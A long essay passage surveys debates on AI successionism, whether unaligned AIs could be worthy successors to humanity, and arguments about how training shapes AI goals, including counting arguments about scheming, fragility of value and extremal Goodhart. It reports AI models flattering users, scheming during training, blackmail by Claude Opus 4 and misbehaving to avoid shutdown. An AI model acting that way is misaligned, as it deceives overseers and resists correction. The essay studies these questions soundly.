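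Patel answered that kinship is not enough to make us comfortable. The Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them. He suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children. Such parents try to bring up a son to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning for him to become president.

This seems right, and it limits what the comparison with children can support. Parents have little reason to complain if a child takes up an odd religion or dislikes their music, but every reason to complain if the child kills people. Sutton's remark about strange values covers only the milder cases. Even the strangest child also has a human brain, so parents' tolerance of their children's values is weak evidence about how they should regard an AI's.

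Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important. An AI that seized power would fail that condition, even if its makers were proud of it. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot really consent to something that will happen whether they agree or not.

### The claim that likeness is the wrong standard

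Google co-founder Larry Page gave an early version of this view at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres quotes a more recent definition from Vox, in which successionists think that AIs could become our moral superiors and that even aligning them with human values would therefore be wrong. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe this sort of thing, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

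The best-known advocate is Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, who argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could just be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella does not welcome every possible AI. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) interviews him about which traits would make a successor worthy and which kinds of succession to avoid.

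Readers disagree about the meaning of Faggella's central term, "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to mean something like the spark of life, and understands Faggella to believe that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, a view Shapiro once shared. A sympathetic reader on LessWrong takes it to mean growth in the complexity of life that respects human individuality, which might not involve replacing anybody. A standard that allows both readings would be hard to apply to an actual AI.

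In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, Hanson argues for a different standard, that a successor must be adaptive. He warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that made earlier civilizations robust. A lineage must survive to do any good, but cockroaches are adaptive too, so adaptiveness alone can't make a successor worth having.

Others would judge AI successors by their welfare. If only total happiness matters, and an AI could be much happier than a person, replacing people could count as an improvement. This standard is at least clear, and it rules out any AI that has no feelings. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, attacks this view in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

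It is harder to tell whether Musk holds this view. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards, but Torres (2026) records in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought he meant AI should replace our species.

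Someone can support giving AI control without accepting human extinction, because people could live on under an all-powerful AI, and its goals might be the same as theirs. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should let such an AI direct its future. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supports this. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community does, but this is not an estimate of how many would accept human extinction.

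Anyone who rejects likeness to humans as the standard for successors needs another standard. In a 2024 paper on artificial successors, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça wrote that it could be very hard to choose the characteristics successors should have, and suggested leaving the choice to an algorithm. But somebody would still have to decide the algorithm's selection criteria.

One critic of successionism illustrates the danger by imagining an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and more birdlike than the originals. The replacement would have more of every quality you say you like in the real forest, but you would be foolish to accept, because you can't list everything you like. A commenter replied that this was unfair, since it is easy to imagine a much better forest, with redwood-sized trees that have natural handholds for climbing, plenty of moose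 and wolves, and no ticks. The commenter has a point, but we can tell that this forest is better because it has more of what people already love about forests.

Soares similarly argues that people who call human values flawed must be judging them by some other standard that they also hold. Someone who wants to be fair to aliens, even aliens who would never return the favor, is acting on a human value. On this view, a successor need not share our tastes or customs, but we could call it worthy only if it satisfied something we care about on reflection. A philosopher who believes in moral truths independent of any mind would disagree, and might hope that AIs will see those truths better than we do. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make AIs act on those truths.

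### Which unaligned AIs would be good successors?

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an unaligned AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought more reflection could move that figure to zero or to over 90 percent.

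Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether an AI can suffer or be happy, so that we ought to treat it well. The other is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still want something terrible. He worries that compassionate people will move from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of whatever it does, particularly as companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. He also thinks that comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children. People who imagine our mind children spreading through the galaxy and making some strange sort of art should also imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and making some strange sort of profit. (He doesn't think either comparison is at all accurate.)

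Christiano tries to show that some unaligned AIs could be good successors by describing a plan that he admits is wildly impractical. Developers simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilization. Shortly before that civilization reaches our level, they show it the real world and give it control. If every civilization in the universe did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, which Christiano thinks would be much better than each running a 10 percent risk of extinction.

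A selfish civilization could exploit this plan by keeping its own planet and receiving another whenever somebody simulated it. Christiano proposes studying the simulated people first and giving control only to those who would do the same for strangers. A commenter pointed out that the simulated people would also have to choose carefully, or they might hand control to a selfish civilization themselves. This would be hard to check in advance, because a full test would require simulating them while they simulated somebody else.

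Such a civilization would run on computers, and its members would share no ancestors with us. Christiano still thinks it especially likely to be a good successor if the process that produced it was like the one that produced us. Hanson, by contrast, counts a language model as a close relative because it has learned from our culture, even though its training is nothing like evolution. The simulated people may have learned nothing from our culture, but they evolved, and they probably had to raise children and get along with neighbors. If the kind of process matters more than the line of descent, an AI could be our child in Hanson's sense and still be a worse successor than the simulated people.

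Some readers objected that Christiano had not found an unaligned AI worth having, because a civilization we choose for its kindness is aligned with us in the way that matters. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what we want. But the objection does suggest that a good successor would have to share some of our values, however it came to have them. Christiano regards good successors as a fallback. Even if he knew how to build one, he would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

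Soares is much less hopeful about unaligned AI, although he isn't attached to human bodies or present-day tastes. In an essay on what would make the far future good, he writes that he wants our children to have values that would astonish him, and that he hopes people will build and befriend conscious minds in silicon. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone instead and fill the universe with copies of some dull structure, with nobody there to enjoy them. He is about 90 percent confident that if we made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious.

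He calls such numbers off the cuff, and they depend on a theory of consciousness that he does not set out. He thinks human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history, and that some evolved aliens may share it but training an AI to be clever is unlikely to reproduce it. If he is right, most misaligned AIs would not be strange children, because they would not be conscious. Hanson could object that developers do not pick AIs at random, and that a mind trained on human culture may be far more like us than a random one.

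## The argument that AI goals could come from a far wider range

Soares's thought experiment about making superintelligent AIs at random relies on an older idea, that the range of possible minds is far wider than the range human descendants could grow into. He and Yudkowsky have since argued that training in particular would give an AI strange values. This later argument is about which values an AI is likely to have, not just which minds are possible, though people often treat it and the older idea as a single argument.

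### The map of possible minds

Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds in his 2008 essay on mind design, on Read the Sequences. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't be too different from one another. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand people. The ellipse lies within a larger volume of posthuman minds, which includes everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including possible AIs so odd that they aren't even posthuman.

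The essay begins with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has hardly changed in two billion years. Once many other genes depend on a gene, almost any mutation in it will break something, so such genes rarely change. Humans therefore share some machinery with petunias. Two AI designs need not share any, and Yudkowsky writes that they might be less alike than a human and a petunia. He compares having a word for "AI" to having one for everything that isn't a duck.

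He concluded only that we should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Even if we consider only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, there are about two to the trillionth power of them, and each is another chance for such a claim to be false. The advice applies to pessimists as well, since "every AI would want to get rid of us" is also a claim about all minds of a certain sort.

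The map is consistent with much of Hanson's argument. Yudkowsky describes only minds inside the transhuman ellipse as people in our sense. Posthumans can lie outside it, so our descendants could become unrecognisable even if nobody built an AI. The posthuman region is limited only by what a transhuman might grow up into, and transhumans who could rewrite their own minds might grow up into almost anything. Engineers could also, in principle, build an AI that belonged anywhere on the map, even inside the human dot.

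The map also sorts minds by their design, not by what they want. An AI could want what people want despite having a design very different from ours, and even a being with a nearly human brain could want something horrible. The map makes it plausible that some possible AIs are stranger than any posthuman, but it gives no reason to think anybody will build one.

### Similar processes, similar values

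In his 2022 essay on the far future, Soares gave a better reason to expect a gap. He expects minds that come from similar processes to share more values, and he uses this to rank four futures. In the best, people build superintelligent AI and successfully aim it at what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. In the second, humans somehow carry on without ever developing superintelligence. In the third, a random alien species takes over and acts on its own extrapolated wishes. In the worst, humans build a superintelligent AI, fail to align it and lose control to it. Soares has a "vague intuition" that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step.

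Soares ranks the aliens above the misaligned AI because they would come from different selection processes. Natural selection favors whatever persists and spreads over many generations, while AI developers favor whatever does well at tasks they hope require intelligence. Aliens would probably also have grown each new brain from a limited set of genes and had to get along in societies. Soares doesn't expect them to share our values exactly, but he finds it quite plausible that their values would overlap a lot with ours, and not plausible that a misaligned AI's would.

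His explanation of human kindness toward strangers shows how much history a single value might need. Our ancestors' success depended on more people than their close relatives. They weren't clever enough to calculate what each kind act was worth to their genes, so their sympathy spread more widely than it strictly had to. They then became powerful so fast that selection had no time to shrink it again. Some aliens may have been through something similar. Soares doubts that developers could copy the process by keeping AIs in a pen together and rewarding the ones that proliferate. He thinks they would get the pen wrong in many ways, and that the AIs would still kill us. (He would presumably say the same of cheap versions of Christiano's simulated civilization.)

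Overlap can make things worse as well as better. Aliens who understood suffering as we do might enjoy causing it, as some humans do, whereas an AI with no interest in suffering would have no such motive. Soares guesses that overlap helps on balance, but admits it is hard to generalize from the one intelligent species we know.

The ranking is limited evidence about posthuman descendants, because the humans in the second future have neither superintelligence nor radical intelligence amplification and so are much like us. Soares doesn't say where he would rank a line of brain emulations that had edited itself for ten thousand years. Those emulations would have started with evolved values, but most of the changes since then would have come from editing. By his own reasoning, they might belong above the aliens or well below them, depending on how much of those values the editing preserved. The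 ranking is also not evidence about how likely an AI is to be misaligned, because Soares assumes misalignment in describing the fourth future.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a milder claim in an online discussion of Hanson's views. Hanson had written that he saw no obvious limits to the values human culture can produce, and that genetic engineering and emulation would only add to the variety. Garfinkel answered that human biology very strongly biases people toward certain values, even if it sets no hard limits, and that AI systems need not have the same biases. He concluded that anyone who worries about future agents with very different and bad values should naturally worry most about AI. He also thought that the change AI brings could be much worse by our standards than the change from foraging to farming was by the standards of foragers.

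Garfinkel's claim fits the history that Hanson relies on. Cultures have disagreed enormously about whom to marry, whom to obey and whom it is acceptable to kill, but they have all had to raise children who become attached to their caregivers. Such a bias can last through any amount of cultural change. It might not last through deliberate changes to the brain, so on Garfinkel's view our descendants have an advantage over AI only as long as they keep the relevant biology or copy it faithfully. He also claims only that AIs *need not* share our biases; whether they do will depend on how people make them.

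### How training could produce unintended wants

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a mind can come to want things that nobody intended. They begin with squirrels, which evolved an urge to hide nuts because those that hid nuts survived more winters. In principle, a squirrel could want only to pass on its genes, and hide nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring. But it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. That was much harder for natural selection to produce than an urge, and squirrels had to survive winters long before such a brain could have evolved.

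Our liking for sugar has a similar history, because genes could link pleasure to a taste far more easily than to the idea of nutrition, which required knowledge our ancestors lacked.

Developers train a language model by *gradient descent*, adjusting the numbers in the network a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better behavior at the time, as natural selection did with the squirrels. For example, training has often rewarded models for flattering users, and some models seem to have developed something like an urge to flatter, which they follow even when the user is at risk of psychosis. The training data may also fit two goals equally well. If people reward the answers they find helpful, an AI can earn the reward whether it wants to help them or wants them to say it helped.

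Another page on the site gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like bright colors, moving its arm in smooth patterns, or getting approving looks from the owner, and most likely it has many such preferences. While there is a barn to paint, nobody can tell which of these it has. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI's good behavior as a balance among many internal forces, which depends partly on how intelligent the AI is and what it encounters. If it became much smarter or gained control over its surroundings, the balance could shift and it might lose interest in barns.

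They point out that something like this has already happened to us. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, most people weren't interested. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked people to imagine paying a dollar to have a million children born the next year with one of their chromosomes each. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this would be genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 percent said no. (The authors warn against taking this too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers.)

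Yudkowsky and Soares's account of empathy gives a more specific reason to expect AIs to differ from evolved minds. People have to predict other people, and a human brain can do this partly by reusing its own machinery. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that this shortcut is part of the reason we wince at other people's pain. Evolution could find the shortcut easily because human brains share a design, but an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse. They add in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in hunter-gatherer bands, while AIs learn from human text and artificial problems. If they are right, emulations and altered humans would inherit a capacity for empathy that AIs would lack unless training happened to produce it another way.

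On this account, an AI probably won't want exactly what its developers intended, but how far off its wants will be remains unclear. The comparison with evolution may exaggerate the distance. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and helpfulness are before developers begin training them to be honest and helpful. A LessWrong post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, argues, much as Boudry does, that training a model for a task is more like breeding than natural selection. Developers can still breed for a trait they don't want, as the urge to flatter shows, though people noticed that one.

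Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that they aren't worried about people giving a superintelligence a foolish instruction that it obeys to the letter. They expect the AI to understand us perfectly well and to want something else. Some critics attack the older worry about foolish instructions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports asking an AI model what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it would still try to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to understand what people meant, but a model's description of how it would behave is weak evidence about what it wants.

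### From a wide range to a probable outcome

A *counting argument* is the inference that an AI's goals will probably be unlike ours because most possible goals are. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that this inference has been the core of Yudkowsky's case since the 2008 map. As evidence, Gyges cites a later post in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile. Gyges also cites the claim in the 2025 book that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how people train it.

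Gyges compares this to a creationist argument that a random search would never find a working protein because so few of the possible ones work. Evolution instead modifies proteins that already work, and working proteins tend to resemble one another. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96 percent similar, so once evolution had produced one, relatively few changes could produce the other. Developers likewise start from the AI systems and human data they already have.

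This is a good objection to the line about random utility functions, but it isn't fair to the whole of the 2025 case. The story about the squirrels is about how a process works, and it would be just as strong if there were only a hundred possible goals. Still, that story alone doesn't justify a claim as strong as "vanishingly unlikely".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test this kind of reasoning on a case where we know the answer. They are responding to Carlsmith's argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope parody this with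 an argument about memorization. A network that has learned a genuine pattern must give specific answers to new problems, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any answers to new problems. There are many more ways to memorize than to learn, so by the same reasoning networks should always memorize, and we know that they don't.

They work this out for a network that other researchers had trained on 992 problems to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Keeping only the assignments that get all 992 problems right removes about 4,300 of those digits. Almost all the remaining assignments are nonsense outside the training examples. One picked at random would get about one in 20,000 new problems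 right, but the real network learned to solve problems it had never seen.

Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on anything else, and they were often close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training found a solution with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data in a region full of solutions that scored below 53 percent, where guessing would score 50. So gradient descent doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data.

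Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should consider all outcomes equally probable if you have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere it gives different answers depending on how you divide up the outcomes. In the extreme case, if you divide them into an event happening and not happening, the rule gives any event a 50 percent chance.

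A puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrates the difficulty. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is one third if you pick the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, one half if you pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until you say how you are choosing. The same is true of goals. A list of possible goals could have a single entry for kindness or a million entries for slightly different sorts of kindness, and the proportion of kind goals would change with the list.

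In an online exchange about this puzzle in May 2026, one participant replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of goals, unless its author had deliberately built in a lot of information about humans. This seems correct, but the other side had a good answer. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't hard for natural selection to produce legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces AIs that don't kill us, and we can't work that out from the share of friendly goals in a list.

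### What the parody leaves standing

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody doesn't justify so much confidence. In his reply, Carlsmith asks us to suppose that all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We can reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that Bob played golf the week before, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about the golf, but that gives us little reason to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

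Carlsmith is right that counting possible goals can be a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else. He is also right that knowing which properties training favors would improve on it. If networks avoid memorizing because training favors some property, and if schemers lack that property, then the success of ordinary networks would be evidence against scheming. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favor strange goals, since kindness toward people is complicated to specify. And people who know how AIs are trained know much more than Carlsmith's diner-watcher, so the count should have little effect on their final estimate.

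Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later commented that the parody differs from its target in an important way. A network that has memorized its sums will get new sums wrong, and a test will reveal this. But a highly capable AI that understands it is in training would do best to give the right answers until training is over, almost whatever it wants. Its behavior in training would then be no evidence about its goal. Byrnes accepts that scheming takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this makes scheming somewhat less likely. He also isn't sure that this is a good way to think about present-day language models.

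When situations in training do separate two goals, a few of them can be enough to correct a wrong one. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin if it was elsewhere. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. In principle the AI could have learned some bizarre rule that fit those few extra games, but it learned to go for the coin.

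Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a hidden goal for anyone to miss. They recall that the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory of natural selection because selection could not settle whether frogs aim at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, either aim feeds the frog. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. In their view, evolution or training only has to produce good behavior in the situations that are likely to arise, and talk about goals is just a way of describing that behavior. Carlsmith objects that goals do sometimes explain behavior. Someone may buy a ticket to New York because they want to be in New York and have worked out how to get there. And even if Belrose and Pope are right about frogs, an AI that came to direct the future would face situations quite unlike its training, so we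 would still need to know how it would behave in them.

### What the size of the range can tell us

The chance that a trained AI has humanlike values depends on how much probability training puts on those values, not on how many other value systems are possible. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000,000 possible value systems, of which 100 are humanlike. If an AI's values were drawn uniformly from the million, the chance that they would be humanlike would be 0.01 percent. If training instead puts 60 percent of its probability on those 100, the chance is 60 percent. Adding another 999 million strange value systems would lower the chance under a uniform draw to one in ten million, but the chance for the trained AI would still be 60 percent as long as training put the same probability on the humanlike 100.

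We can, however, use the counts to calculate how strongly training must favor humanlike values. To reach 60 percent with the original million, training has to make each humanlike value system about 15,000 times as likely, on average, as each of the others. Very little data can do this if it is the right kind. In the addition example, learning the answer to a single problem rules out all but one in 19,999 of the possible assignments.

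More training data can't make humanlike values more likely if AIs with other values would behave the same way in training. Suppose training eliminates every value system that ever leads to bad behavior in training, leaving the 100 humanlike ones and 900 strange ones that lead AIs to behave well for different reasons. If training is equally likely to produce any of these thousand, the chance of humanlike values is 10 percent. It will still be 10 percent after a billion more examples of good behavior, because all thousand would have produced the same examples. To raise it, developers would need situations in which the strange AIs behaved differently from the humanlike ones, or a training method that favored humanlike values for some other reason, such as the material the AI learned from.

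### Whether human text makes the difference

Gyges thinks it would be much harder to build something intelligent without giving it a lot of information about human values, since developers would have to leave out all of language. Carlsmith concludes more cautiously that an AI can understand kindness without being kind, but that kindness is more likely to help shape its motives if it has had the concept from an early stage.

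Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data helps, but only a little. On the book's website, they compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for just the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their spelling. The monkeys become astronomically more likely to succeed, but they will still fail. This comparison assumes what they need to prove. Monkeys hit keys more or less at random, whereas a language model trained on human text can easily recite *Hamlet*. Caring about people may be much harder to learn than a play, but the comparison doesn't show that.

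*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* makes a better argument by distinguishing the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many people. A model that predicts text has to continue a swindler's letter as skillfully as a saint's, so it must be able to represent a huge variety of human motives. We can't infer from this which of those motives, if any, will drive the model when it acts for itself. Later training has to determine that, and it could produce motives that aren't human at all.

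If an AI did come to care about people a little, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes an AI that wants free people to get what they want, as one preference among billions. It might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would die the first time someone wished for that. Or it might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. The argument depends on the fragility of value, the claim that a future can lose almost all its worth if the values that shape it are slightly wrong. If so, a future shaped by human descendants may be at risk too.

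Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems would look strange if we really understood them. But he thinks that strange motives can be safe. An image classifier makes some mistakes that no human would make and is still reliable enough to use, and an AI with an alien mind could likewise be relied on to refuse to seize power. Building AIs like that may be a good plan for the next few years, but it doesn't help with AI successors, which would direct the future in place of humans. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world if it pursued them with enough power.

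The same disagreement about causes affects which successors people want to create. Gyges reports that Yudkowsky has urged people to work on making humans more intelligent, including by genetic engineering, instead of working on AI alignment. Gyges finds this baffling because researchers can read every number inside an AI but can't do anything similar with a living brain, so enhanced humans would be harder to understand. That may be true, but we usually trust people without inspecting their neurons, partly because we know what sort of thing a human being is. An enhanced human would begin with a human brain. If Garfinkel is right about biological bias, that starting point is an advantage, though every further change to the brain could reduce it.

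Even Hanson concedes the possibility that Yudkowsky's map illustrates. The dispute is over whether the methods developers actually use will lead to values further from ours than human descendants would reach. The stories about squirrels and empathy give some reason to believe they will, but the claim needs evidence from trained systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this evidence must come from edge cases, because an AI that truly wants to help and one with stranger drives will behave alike in ordinary situations. They cite cases such as blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4. Carlsmith answers that anyone who counts the bad cases as evidence should count the good ones too, and that models have often behaved well in situations unlike their training. He adds that when models have misbehaved, they have mostly done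 so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown.

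## The argument that most human descendants would fail the same test

Yudkowsky and Soares think slightly wrong values can lead to the loss of nearly everything that matters. If they are right, humans are a danger as well as AI, because people's values differ slightly from one another's, and our descendants' values will probably differ from ours by more.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky defended the *fragility of value* in an essay he wrote soon after his 2008 exchange with Hanson. He argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, in detail, from human morality. If things go well, he expects strange beings to pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and he doesn't want the future to resemble the present. He fears a dull universe, such as one run by a *paperclipper*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as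 possible.

Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but not contact with reality, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure that this is possible.

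Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several values would be fatal, but he doesn't claim this of every value. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important values to keep, and says we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these. So a successor with no sense of humor could presumably still pass the test.

The argument depends heavily on how values combine. If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equally important things, losing one would remove 10 percent of the value. If it were their product, losing one would remove all of it, and getting 90 percent of each would leave only 35 percent of the possible value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* treats value as a product of many factors, so that mostly great futures are rare even among those that do well on average. Consciousness seems to be such a factor, since more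 discoveries don't help if nobody experiences anything. It is much less obvious that a future without music or humor would be worthless.

One critic answered Yudkowsky by comparing which animals get bored. Spiders, sea urchins and perhaps alligators seem not to mind monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that get bored tend to live long lives in varied surroundings, where they have to keep learning. The critic concluded that boredom will survive as long as minds have to compete in a changing world. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument by saying that a mind can explore until exploring stops being useful and then repeat the best thing it has found, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake. Competition might therefore preserve curiosity in both AIs and human descendants without preserving this desire for novelty, which is the part he values.

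### People who already fail the test

Some people hold values that Yudkowsky says would empty the future of value. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) reports that several of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine. The LessWrong post *Against against boredom* answers an earlier post, whose writer replies in the comments that we might eventually do well to remove boredom and maximize pleasure directly, though he would wait until we understood all the consequences. If one of these people had complete control of the future and would still hold these values on reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard that person as a kind of paperclipper.

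People who agree about everyday morality can still disagree completely about an ideal universe. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They may give to the same charities, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which run together for several stations, then separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Selfishness is a simpler source of disagreement, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

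Reflection may not remove these differences. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. Soares expects an early AI's eventual goals to depend on exactly how it resolves its conflicting drives. Carlsmith asks how people are any different. He grants that humans start out much closer to each other than to AIs, because they share genes, bodies and ways of growing up. But nobody has shown that this is close enough, and the argument for fragility sets no limit on how small a fatal difference can be.

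Taken to its extreme, the reasoning would make you distrust your own future self. You might read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different, so the only safe dictator would be your present self. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclipper. But he argues that anyone who wants to avoid the extreme conclusion has to qualify the premises or find a fact about humans that softens them.

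The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* accepts much of the conclusion for posthuman descendants. It argues that selection would make them "less like humans and more like paperclippers", and that people who worry about this in AI should also worry about it in enhanced humans. It bases value on similarity to present human experience. A commenter objected that a species without humor or friendship would wrongly dismiss ours by that standard. The objection seems right, but it applies less to Yudkowsky, who welcomes unfamiliar pleasures as long as the values behind them survive.

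### How much a slightly wrong goal costs

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is *extremal Goodhart*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. In the extremal version, two goals go together in ordinary cases, but the correlation breaks down when someone searches an enormous range of outcomes for the one that best satisfies the wrong goal. That outcome may be no better by the right goal than one picked at random.

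A simple calculation shows that this can happen but need not. Suppose each possible outcome has two scores, one for how much we want it and one for how much our successor does. The scores are jointly normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is *r*, so they always match if *r* = 1 and are unrelated if *r* = 0. The successor examines a million outcomes and chooses the one it likes best. The highest of a million such scores is about 4.86 on average, so our expected score for the chosen outcome is 4.86*r*, compared with 4.86 if we had chosen for ourselves.

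If a successor's values had a correlation of 0.9 with ours, we would keep 90 percent of the attainable value, and with a correlation of 0.3 we would keep 30 percent. If the first successor were a human descendant and the second an AI, they would differ only in degree, and neither would ruin the future. A wider search would even help us, because both would find outcomes that were better by our standards as well as theirs.

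Now suppose the successor's score is identical to ours except for ten outcomes in every million. In those ten, something unrelated to our values adds a random amount, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 153. The correlation across all outcomes is still 0.9. But the successor will now almost always choose one of the ten, since no ordinary outcome scores anywhere near 200, and our expected score falls to about 0.02. If the standard deviation is about 1,000 instead, the correlation is 0.3 and our expected score is still close to zero.

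| Correlation | How the goals differ | Share of value kept, best of 1,000 | Share of value kept, best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Normally distributed differences | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | Normally distributed differences | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | Rare, enormous differences | over 99% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | Rare, enormous differences | over 99% | under 1% |

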